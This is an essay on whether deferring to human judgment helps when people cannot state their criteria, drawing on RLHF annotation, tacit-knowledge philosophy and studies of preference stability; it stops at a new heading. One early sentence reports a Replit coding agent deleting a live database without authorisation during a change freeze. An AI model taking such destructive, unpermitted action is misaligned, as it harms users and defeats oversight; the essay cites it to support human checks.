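# Whether deferring to humans helps when people cannot state their own criteria

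## What does it mean to defer to someone who cannot state their criteria?

In the design of AI systems, deferral means that a system hands a decision to a person instead of making it itself. Designers often use it when an instruction depends on a word that nobody has managed to define as a rule, such as "tasteful" for a joke, "reasonable" for a delay, or "exceptional" for a hardship. The person can answer yes or no in a particular case but usually cannot state a rule either. When pressed for one, they have no answer or give a reason that would produce the wrong result in the next case. It is therefore unclear what deferral achieves, and whether the person's answer supplies the missing definition.

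A verdict is the decision on one case, as distinct from the reasons for it. A criterion is the standard that separates right verdicts from wrong ones in a class of cases, whether or not anyone can state it. The formalisation gap is the difference between what people mean by a standard and any explicit rule, rubric or objective that someone writes to capture it. Inarticulate judgment is a verdict from someone who cannot state the criterion that produced it, as when an American judge said of obscenity, "I know it when I see it".

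### Where AI systems defer today

Some deferral happens before a system reaches any user. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer hires annotators to rank alternative outputs of a language model by some standard, such as harmfulness. The developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, then uses them to build a reward model, which scores any output. The developer then adjusts the language model towards outputs that score well. Coyne quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who valued RLHF for drawing on intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Those researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

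People also approve what a system does once it is running. This matters most for agents, which carry out long chains of steps such as editing and testing software. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a check before any irreversible action, and cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes. It also cites Google's report that AI now generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

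People also review automated decisions about other people, such as decisions on loans or benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It distinguishes overseers who are in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring, and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). None of these roles requires the overseer to be able to define the standard.

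### Three ways of being unable to say

Suppose a charity runs an emergency fund for people in "exceptional hardship". A system reads the applications, approves or refuses the clear cases, and sends the rest to a caseworker. In under a minute, she approves a grant for a man whose employer cut his hours in the week his boiler failed. She refuses the next applicant, who has a lower income and larger debts. The charity's director asks her for the rule she uses, and she writes a page. When the director applies it to last month's files, she disagrees with a third of the results.

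She may have a criterion that she could state but hasn't. Perhaps she has been looking for a loss that money next month could not undo, such as an eviction, and nobody has questioned her patiently enough to bring that out. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. According to the summary of his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* at Chicago Reference, the term covers things that people could describe in principle if someone put in the effort. Deferring to her is then a stopgap. It gives today's applicants sound decisions, and somebody could draft the rule from her past verdicts. Once a working rule exists, asking her does not make the decisions it covers more accurate.

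Or her criterion may be tacit, a term that comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in a stronger sense. She would decide the same file the same way next month, and colleagues who learned the work beside her would agree, yet every rule that anyone drafts gets some cases wrong. Deferring to her then lets the charity use a standard that its written instructions cannot express, and deferring would still be useful if those instructions were better drafted.

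*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that shared standards of this kind exist. It collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including decisions to accept papers, merge code and give prizes to stories. It then compared models that learned directly from the texts and judgments with models that could use only criteria written as programs or in words. The stated criteria accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and for 61 to 85 per cent in a group that included creative writing and peer review. The paper rules out several competing explanations for the remainder but does not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. The legal texts were patents and public comments on regulations, so the figures are little help in judging how much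 of "exceptional hardship" a good drafter could put into words.

The last possibility is that the caseworker has no criterion. She reacts to each file on the spot, and her reaction depends on the file she read before or on a phrase the applicant happened to use. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a good deal of annotation is like this. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. In two sets of annotation data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators also failed to notice that the preference in front of them was the opposite of the one they had given. If the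 caseworker has no criterion, deferring to her produces a decision that depends largely on chance and gives very little information about hardship.

Ghafouri and colleagues place responses along a spectrum, and allow that someone who prefers one option in 75 per cent of contexts has a real, if weak, preference worth recording. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that some choices are hard because the options are "on a par": each is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and they are not equal either. On her account, the options themselves rule out tossing a coin in a hard choice, but not when the choice is merely uncertain or the relevant word is merely vague. The fund might, for example, have money for one more grant and two candidates, a woman about to lose her flat and a man who cannot pay to reach his dying father. If Chang is right and the two are on a par, a caseworker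 who can cite no criterion for ranking them has not failed at anything, but it would still be wrong for the system to pick at random.

A single yes from the caseworker doesn't show which condition she is in, so the charity has to look at many of her verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. The charity could test for stability by slipping old files back into her pile with the names changed. If her verdicts stay the same, she has a criterion of some kind. A serious attempt to write it down will then suggest whether it is unstated or tacit, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't be written down. Her criterion may also be stable but wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative"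 will pass a retest while measuring something the developer did not intend. A caseworker who took "exceptional" to mean "unusual" when the trustees meant "severe" would pass too.

### The sceptical argument

The doubt about deferral can now take the form of an argument.

1. The system has no rule that settles whether this applicant's hardship is exceptional.
2. The caseworker has no such rule either.
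3. So handing the case to the caseworker gains nothing.

The conclusion does not follow from the two steps before it. It needs a further premise, that whoever lacks a rule for applying a word also lacks the ability to judge whether the word applies. Philosophers have argued over a close relative of that premise for a long time. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, traces the modern debate to a 1966 paper by P. T. Geach on Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Geach accused Plato's Socrates of holding that nobody knows they are applying a term correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it. He called this a fallacy, and his reply was blunt: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". A set of examples may serve better than a definition, and people who broadly agree on the examples can go looking for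 a criterion that fits them. (Whether Socrates held the view is disputed. Several scholars deny it; Wolfsdorf thinks the early dialogues commit him to it.)

Roderick Chisholm described a more general version of this dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he distinguished methodism, which starts from criteria and uses them to identify what people know, from particularism, which starts from cases of knowledge and works out the criteria afterwards. The sceptical argument relies on something like methodism about hardship. A particularist can say that the caseworker knows this man qualifies, and that any criterion found later will have to be judged against verdicts like hers.

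That refutes the premise as a general claim, but a weaker version is harder to refute and bears more directly on deferral. Some of the scholars Wolfsdorf discusses read Socrates as holding only that a definition is necessary for borderline or controversial cases, or for judging in general. Nobody needs a definition to see that a family whose home has burnt down is in exceptional hardship, but the system pays that family without asking anyone. The caseworker receives the doubtful files, where skill with clear examples guarantees least. This objection has a partial answer, because a file that is doubtful for the system may be clear to her. But that depends on the caseworker, and Geach's point about definitions cannot establish it.

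*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses the sceptic's second step to argue for deferral. On this view, human overseers can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that resist codification, and if anyone could codify those abilities, someone probably would already have built them into the system or its automated supervisor. The person therefore adds what no rule-book contains. This is too quick, since a criterion may also be missing from the system simply because nobody interviewed people to find out what it was. The reply to the sceptic also applies to machines. If a judge can do without a rule, a system without a rule may be able to judge too, and the directly trained models of Spangher and colleagues did pick up some of what their stated criteria missed. Rejecting the hidden premise makes it possible that the caseworker judges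 well, but does not show that she judges better than the system.

### Judging better and being entitled to decide

The argument also wrongly assumes that a more accurate verdict is the only thing to gain from a handover. People often have a claim to decide that does not rest on accuracy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) allows for this in its definition of deference, under which an AI system defers on certain decisions possibly even when it has the better estimate of what is right or of what people will later prefer. Its analogy is a doctor who is confident that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but expects him to refuse. The law requires his consent, so she must still ask him and may not slip the drug in with his other medicines. He does not have to give a criterion for refusing, because the decision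 is his.

Coyne makes the same distinction within RLHF. Annotators may supply evidence, in which case their verdicts matter for their content and how well it tracks some independent standard, or they may hold authority, in which case the verdicts matter because of who gave them. For agents, Li and colleagues similarly distinguish clarifying an existing intention, which supplies information, from setting or revising a goal, which requires standing that institutional rules confer.

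If the charity defers to the caseworker because she judges well, it loses that reason once it learns that she is inconsistent or that a model does better on the same files. If it defers because the trustees gave her the decision, the same findings may justify retraining her or changing the arrangement, but the decision is hers until someone changes the arrangement. Both reasons can apply at once. Coyne, taking an example from the philosopher David Estlund, says people have reason to accept jury verdicts both because juries tend to reach correct verdicts and because their members are drawn at random from the population.

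Sometimes neither reason applies. Coyne describes a third role, extension, in which annotators try to answer as the system's designers would. OpenAI researchers described using annotators this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, that they answered annotators' questions about edge cases, and that they screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' rankings. In this role, the annotator saves the designers time, but the designers have no reason to defer to a verdict they disagree with. A caseworker whose job is to guess what the trustees would say is in the same position.

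Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority merely by being an annotator. He thinks authority requires a random or representative group, and the designers' consent to be bound by it. Critch and Krueger warn that too much deference could be catastrophic, as when a system that runs a city's electrical grid shuts it down because one person told it to. Their patient is also deciding about his own body, whereas the caseworker is deciding about somebody else's rent, so an applicant she turns down without a reason can fairly ask what gives her the right to decide.

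## Can people apply a standard they cannot state?

An applicant whom the caseworker refuses without a reason may doubt that the caseworker applied any standard at all. Geach's point about definitions does little to answer this doubt, since someone who was guessing would lack a definition too. A better answer would be evidence that people apply standards they cannot state, and apply them well enough to be worth consulting.

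Polanyi thought that people constantly apply standards they cannot state. Spangher and colleagues quote his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but cannot explain how. This is hard to dispute, partly because someone who keeps mistaking strangers for friends soon finds out. A caseworker who misjudges hardship may never find out, because the family she refuses goes away. Face recognition therefore shows that people can know things they cannot put into words, but it leaves open whether moral judgments are ever knowledge of this kind.

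### Competence without a code

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that people can apply a standard they cannot state. His example is kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and McDowell treats this reliability as a form of knowledge, rather like perception. She may be unable to say what she is responding to, and she need not even have the concept of kindness, so long as she sees what she does as the thing to do.

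McDowell finds it implausible that any adult moral outlook could be reduced to general principles, even ones the person could not recite. However carefully someone drafts a code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, and not because they have changed their mind. For example, sparing people's feelings is usually kind, but sometimes another person's right matters more, and McDowell holds that someone who cannot tell when it does lacks the full virtue of kindness. A complete rule for kindness would therefore have to settle when rights come before feelings, and do the same for every other consideration that might arise.

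A sceptic may doubt that a caseworker applies the same standard on Tuesday and Wednesday if no rule connects the two decisions. McDowell replies with an argument from Wittgenstein about a case where the rule could hardly be clearer. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fitted both his understanding of the instruction and the teacher's, and even his saying "I'm adding 2 each time" would not have revealed the difference. According to McDowell, when people confidently expect one another to continue a series correctly, they rely on a shared sense of what is similar to what, which belongs to a common way of life, and not on having detected a rule at work in each other's minds. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then depending on it is not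 enough reason to dismiss judgments of kindness.

The argument matters most for disputed cases. Suppose the caseworker and a colleague disagree about a file, and she runs out of arguments and says "But don't you see?" The sceptic says that either she could in principle state a formula that would settle the matter, so her criterion is merely unstated, or there is no formula, and she is simply deciding and is wrong to think she is getting anything right. McDowell rejects both options. He thinks she may be seeing something in this case that her colleague has missed, even if there is no formula. She can still argue her case by redescribing the applicant's situation or reminding her colleague what the fund is for. Such remarks may persuade him, but they will never compel him as a proof would.

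McDowell points out that a pupil can see a few examples, hear some loose talk about why they come out as they do, and then handle new cases unaided. This is remarkable. Supposing that the pupil has worked out a universal formula from the examples makes it harder to explain, though it may seem to help, because the pupil would have had to guess a formula that the teacher cannot state either.

The claim that virtue resists codification depends on McDowell's demanding idea that a virtue never leads to wrong conduct. If kindness only supplies a reason that other reasons can outweigh, a code for kindness looks more feasible, although somebody must still weigh the reasons. This objection does not affect the argument about consistency, which removes the sceptic's reason for thinking that people without a rule cannot be applying a standard. But McDowell starts from a person who gets things right,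 and gives no test for recognising one. A charity caseworker who dislikes people from a certain housing estate can say "But don't you see?" as sincerely as one who judges well.

### Why Rawls wanted verdicts without principles

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), John Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can establish that it is reasonable. His approach was to take competent people's considered judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would produce the same judgments. He wanted judges who had looked into the facts and had nothing personal at stake. Even if they had ethical principles, he wanted them to judge without consciously applying them, because otherwise it would be circular to test principles against their judgments.

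If the caseworker decides new files by consulting her page of rules, her verdicts will agree with the page even where it is wrong. When she instead puts the page away and looks at the applicant, a disagreement between her verdict and the page may reveal a mistake in the rules. The director found such disagreements when he applied her rules to last month's files. For Rawls's purposes, those verdicts are useful evidence about the rules because she had not derived them from a rule.

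Judgments made without a stated standard can also look arbitrary, and critics faulted Rawls for relying on them. O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* defends him against R. M. Hare, who accused him of intuitionism and subjectivism, and Peter Singer, who accused him of subjectivism and relativism. O'Neil replies that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges agree about, not on intuitions as such, and thinks that every justification in ethics appeals to consensus at some point. This reply works only if agreement is a sign of competence, and members of a profession can agree because they share a prejudice. Agreement does have a practical advantage over insight, because researchers can measure it.

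### The native speaker

Linguists have measured how people apply standards of grammar they cannot state. Many English speakers accept "Who do you think called?" but not "Who do you think that called?", and few could give a rule that explains the difference. Theories of syntax depend heavily on such reactions. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, explain that speakers have at least partial conscious access to how acceptable a sentence sounds. Linguists generally assume that speakers have no such access to the workings of the mental grammar that helps produce this reaction.

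For about sixty years linguists mostly collected these judgments informally, and critics suspected that the linguists' theories influenced what sounded right to them. To see how much the method mattered, Sprouse and colleagues tested 149 pairs of sentences randomly sampled from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. Each pair contained a sentence that an article had marked as unacceptable and a similar one that was supposed to be better. Of the 936 participants, none of whom were linguists, some rated sentences on a seven-point scale, others gave each sentence a number in proportion to a reference sentence (magnitude estimation), and the rest chose the better sentence of a pair.

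In the forced-choice task, which the researchers consider the most suitable of the three, participants significantly favoured the same sentence as the linguist in 141 pairs, or 95 per cent, with a margin of error between 5.3 and 5.6 points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave figures from 85 to 99 per cent. In two of the pairs that failed, participants significantly favoured the other sentence in all three tasks. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, lists one later replication, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016, as successful. The replication also found that the published contrasts range from very strong to slight or nonexistent.

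People who could offer no rule and had no theory to defend gave the same judgments as specialists on hundreds of sentences, which is a good counterexample to the sceptic's unstated assumption. But the result covers only the kind of judgment the researchers tested, which made up about 48 per cent of the journal's English examples. They did not test judgments about what a sentence means or whom a pronoun refers to. Linzen and Oseki (2018) point out that the debate about reliability had considered only English, and set out to run similar tests in Hebrew and Japanese.

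There are also two reasons for caution in applying the grammar findings to hardship. First, Sprouse and colleagues warn that linguists and the public could agree and both be wrong, for instance if a sentence sounds bad because it is implausible and not because it is ungrammatical. That danger is limited in grammar, because what counts as correct English depends a great deal on how speakers use and react to it. What counts as severe hardship does not depend on caseworkers' reactions in the same way, and caseworkers might all have learned the same mistake from whoever trained them. Second, linguists have written down many rules that ordinary speakers follow without being aware of them. So although grammar shows that people can apply a standard they cannot state, someone else may be able to state it for them.

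### How much do stated criteria leave out?

Spangher and colleagues used their 317 million judgments to investigate something closer to whether anyone could state the standard. They looked at which texts people had already rewarded, rather than asking raters to compare texts. The rewards came from three kinds of setting: decisions by gatekeepers, such as accepting a paper; selections by experts, such as prizes; and votes or other community responses. This gave them 42 prediction tasks, but they compared gap sizes using only the 28 for which they had a usable full model.

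For each task, the researchers compared three models. The most restricted can use only programs, such as one that counts how many failing software tests a change repairs. A broader model adds criteria in ordinary words, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, the most useful criteria included "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The full model learns directly from the texts and the verdicts. The researchers used automated searches to find the criteria. In one, a language model looks at texts with their verdicts, proposes criteria that would predict the verdicts, and tries again on the texts that its criteria misclassified.

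The score for each model is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The articulability gap is a simple subtraction:

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(stated criteria)

Since some verdicts are harder to predict than others, the researchers also work out how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the stated criteria can match:

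articulated share = (AUC(stated criteria) − 0.5) ÷ (AUC(full model) − 0.5)

One task is to predict which stories readers upvoted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Programs alone score 0.609, all the stated criteria together score 0.665, and the full model scores 0.792, which is 0.127 more than the stated criteria. Guessing would score 0.5, so the stated criteria beat it by 0.165 and the full model beats it by 0.292. The articulated share is therefore about 57 per cent. The other 43 per cent is what only the full model could predict about readers' taste.

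| What the models predicted | Programs | Stated criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| How often others cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted programming answers | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
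| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |

Even in fields where stated criteria did well overall, they missed a sizeable share of the predictable preference on some tasks, up to 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in coding. Programs that check whether a mathematical answer is correct hardly predicted which answers people accepted. The mechanics of a joke, such as misdirection followed by a reveal, were difficult to check by program but fairly easy to describe, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

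### Why do more judges make the gap larger?

The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Expert selections were the easiest to capture in stated criteria and community votes the hardest. Spangher and colleagues connect this with what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group holds jointly and that change too often for anyone to put into words. They also mention that expert selections may be easier to capture because a prize jury has to defend its choice, which favours qualities its members can name. A correlation across 28 tasks cannot separate these explanations. Expert selections were also hard for any model to predict, which left less room for a gap to appear.

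This finding makes it harder to cite the study in favour of deferring to one caseworker. The unstated part of the standard was largest where thousands of people had voted, and possibly no single voter held it. For most tasks, the researchers also had only the combined outcome for each text, so they could not separate an unstated standard that people share from differences between individual judges.

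### Is the gap real?

A gap between two models could come from a poor choice of criteria, so the researchers spent much of their effort on rival explanations. To estimate what their search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use for unseen species. If *G* is the improvement from the search so far and *μ* is the proportion of proposals in the last round that were new, then the undiscovered criteria should add at most *G* × *μ* ÷ (1 − *μ*). For instance, if half of the last proposals were new, the missing criteria could add up to as much improvement as the search already has. The estimate assumes that a search tends to find the valuable criteria early. For story upvotes, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. On four other tasks, including which press releases journalists picked up, the estimate was large enough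 that undiscovered criteria might close the gap entirely.

They also considered whether the criteria were good but the models used them badly. Better wording of the instructions added at most 0.05, and using a better language model to apply the criteria added at most 0.031. More flexible ways of combining the scores made no difference. Neither did separate sets of criteria for different subfields, which would have helped if readers of horror and readers of romance wanted opposite things.

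The full model might also have an unfair advantage, because it could be using facts that predict success but have nothing to do with quality, such as where an answer appeared on the page. The researchers listed such features for 13 tasks and removed from the full model's score everything the features could linearly predict. After this correction, the full model still beat the stated criteria on only three tasks, one of which was too close to call. The researchers regard the other ten results as uninformative, because the correction also removes real quality whenever quality correlates with a listed feature (a longer story may also be better). That is reasonable, but it means those ten results don't support the gap either. The two clear wins were on story upvotes and citations, which both measure popularity and are not much like a decision about a hardship grant.

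No expert wrote criteria for the study either. The search drew on a large collection of criteria that people had published, and a language model proposed the rest. An editor who knew the forum well might have proposed better ones. Two people who read texts with large gaps could name some features the texts shared, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but they found it hard to say more exactly what counted as any of these.

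When the full model and the stated criteria picked different texts, people's actual choices usually favoured the full model, with odds of 4.4 to 1 for citations and 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes. The researchers then ran a related comparison on stories and answers written by language models. On average, the full model's top choice stood at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by stated criteria, whereas the top choice by stated criteria reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. In one case, the stated criteria ranked a scene between a necromancer and an apprentice first, with plenty of dialogue and escalation, while the full model's top choice was a quiet first-person account that scored zero for escalation and full marks for voice.

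The asymmetry suggests that selecting texts by a written rubric can miss qualities that people like but cannot state. Texts with those qualities often satisfy the rubric fairly well, but the texts that satisfy it best are less likely to have them. Spangher and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. However, they had no human verdicts on the generated texts and did not train a model on either ranking to see whether its writing drifted.

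The researchers refuse to call the gap tacit knowledge. This matters because the unstated part of a verdict could be something much less admirable.

### People misreport what moved them

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about why they judged as they did. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings that were identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have played any part. They had a stable tendency that they could not state, but it had nothing to do with the quality of the stockings.

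In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that the face they had originally chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness, and the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* who missed a reversal of their own preference showed the same effect.

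These experiments cast more doubt on the reasons people give than on their judgments. Someone who invents a reason for preferring a face may still have had a real preference a minute earlier. The caseworker may have a criterion she cannot name, and any criterion she does name may have had little to do with her decision. Spangher and colleagues cite research on expert prediction which similarly found that experts often have poor insight into which cues they use, and that cues they do not mention can outweigh those they do.

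Moral judgments may work like this too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, with no harm to either. Many participants condemned the pair and gave reasons such as the risk to a child. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded those harms, they ran out of reasons but still condemned the pair. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it to show that people judge by intuition first and then reason mostly to defend that judgment.

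Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many of the participants did have reasons. These participants did not believe the story's assurance that nothing bad would happen, and some thought that breaking a moral norm was itself a reason. Once the researchers accounted for this, few people were dumbfounded in the way Haidt had described. Similarly, a caseworker who seems stubborn for insisting on paying a man whose file says he has family nearby may simply doubt that the family will help. The reply also implies that an interviewer can mistake an unstated reason for no reason, but it does not show that people's reasons are good.

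### Discernment or prejudice?

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) found a troubling case of an unstated criterion in American courts. Judges are supposed to decide whether to jail defendants before trial by assessing risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm on defendants' police photographs and found that the face alone helped predict whom the judges would jail. Defendants who looked well groomed, for example, were more likely to be released, though nobody had written grooming into the standard. Grooming might help predict how a person will behave on release, but it would take evidence about released defendants to show whether it does.

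Their method resembles that of Spangher and colleagues. Both train a model on people's verdicts and find that it can predict something that the official criteria leave out. The calculation doesn't show whether that remainder is taste, as we might assume with short stories, or prejudice, as we might suspect with jail decisions. Someone has to decide which cues belong to the standard. Spangher and colleagues did so partly by asking a language model whether each feature measured the quality of a work or only the circumstances of its selection. In peer review, unidiomatic English with grammatical slips was one of the most predictive of the features they rejected. Together, the 43 rejected features predicted whether reviewers accepted a paper slightly better than the stated criteria did, with a score of 0.690 against 0.668.

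People can therefore apply a standard they cannot state, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but that standard may contain discernment, prejudice or both. The judge's confidence does not show which. A reviewer reacting to clumsy English may sincerely see a weak paper, just as the shoppers sincerely denied caring about position. Someone else has to vary the suspicious feature and see whether the judgment changes. The charity could rewrite some applicants' letters in more fluent English, keep the facts the same, and check whether the caseworker's verdicts change. If she favours the clumsy letters, the trustees might call that a prejudice against educated people. After seeing the result, she might reply that applicants who cannot write a good letter often have nobody to help them, and that this is part of what makes their hardship exceptional.

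## How consistent are judgments made without stated criteria?

Rewriting the letters would show whether good English affects the caseworker's verdicts. The charity also needs to know whether she would give the same file the same verdict twice. If she approves the man with the broken boiler on Monday but would have refused him on Thursday, his hardship can't explain the difference.

### Noise and bias

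Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Some of it occurs within one person, as when a charity caseworker is harsher before lunch. Some occurs between people. One caseworker may always approve a type of applicant that her colleague always refuses, so even though each is consistent, whether an applicant gets money depends on who reads the application. Bias is error in a consistent direction. If everyone at the charity underrates the hardship of people without children, the caseworkers can each be consistent, agree with one another, and still be wrong.

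Retesting the caseworker on old files measures only the noise within one person. The charity has to give two caseworkers the same file to measure the noise between people. Neither test will detect a bias that everybody shares. If one caseworker is stricter than her colleagues, comparing their judgments shows that they differ but not who is wrong.

### How often do people change their answers?

The best recent evidence on how much one person's judgments vary comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people recruited online to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

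The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time when opinion was divided. Only five of the 52 were consistent on every repeated choice. Accidental selections probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

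Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, child dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six choices appeared twice in each of up to five sessions. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the features were evenly split, either two against two or four against four. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so they may slightly overstate the public's consistency if careless people were more likely to drop out.

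On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often where the trade-offs were harder. Over six showings, someone answering by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 34 per cent of the time, not 50 per cent, because the usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. A rate of 20 per cent is therefore closer to guessing than a comparison with 50 per cent would suggest.

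In both studies, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the two patients. People changed their answers most when the scores were close. Part of this pattern could come from the method, since people who answer erratically tend to get small estimated weights, which make every choice look close. But Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size and still found the pattern. The number of differences between patients did not explain it either. In one pair the patients differed on all five features, and people still gave their usual answer 99 per cent of the time. People also spent longer on answers that went against their usual one (for one pair, 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1), which suggests they were not being careless.

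Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and checked how well that person's models agreed. They divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median for answer stability and again at the median for model stability.

| Repeated answers | Models across sessions | People | How they weighed the features |
|---|---|---|---|
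| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

A split at the median puts about half of any population on the unstable side, so the group sizes don't show how many people are unreliable. The researchers also trained a model on each person's answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. Error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable 153, the models also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

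Participants with stable answers showed no sign of being better able to say how they judged. Those who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ratings were least accurate in the two groups with stable answers, who named more features than they used. That difference was borderline, however, and two other measures of self-knowledge showed no difference.

The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients over a couple of weeks. A caseworker with real applicants might be more consistent because she has practice, or less consistent because her files are messier than a table of eight features.

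### Is a changed answer a mistake?

Some changes of mind are improvements. A caseworker who has watched a small debt turn into an eviction should judge the next small debt differently, and a charity that held her to her old verdicts would be ignoring what she had learned. Keswani and colleagues point out that instability in their study was partly systematic, since it correlated with the difficulty of the decision, the number of features a person used and, modestly, the time spent deliberating.

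However, noise would also make verdicts change more often in difficult cases. If the caseworker's attention wanders a little each time she reads a file, her verdict will change only when the considerations on each side nearly balance. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls this response noise. It distinguishes response noise from preference noise, in which the weights themselves vary from one occasion to the next, and from real changes in preference, as when someone simplifies their approach, takes more into account or adopts new values. Changing her verdicts more often in difficult cases shows that a person is not answering at random, but it is no evidence that she is learning.

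A longer run of choices helps only up to a point. Suppose the charity slips the same file into the caseworker's pile eight times, and she refuses it four times and then approves it four times. Because the change lasts, it probably isn't a brief lapse of attention. But she may have met a family ruined by a similar debt, or she may have grown bored and begun to look only at the size of the debt. Either would produce the same eight verdicts. Similarly, the people in the kidney study who came to rely on one feature might have worked out what mattered to them or might simply have been tired.

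Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone's judgment changed, and need to collect reasons as well. That is difficult when people cannot state their criteria, because those whose changes most need explaining may be unable to explain them, or may sincerely give the wrong explanation. Once the caseworker is rested, the charity could at least show her both of her verdicts and ask which one she stands by, which she can answer without stating a criterion. She may stand by neither, and if the options are on a par, as Chang thinks they sometimes are, there was no settled answer for her to depart from.

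### Officials in the same building

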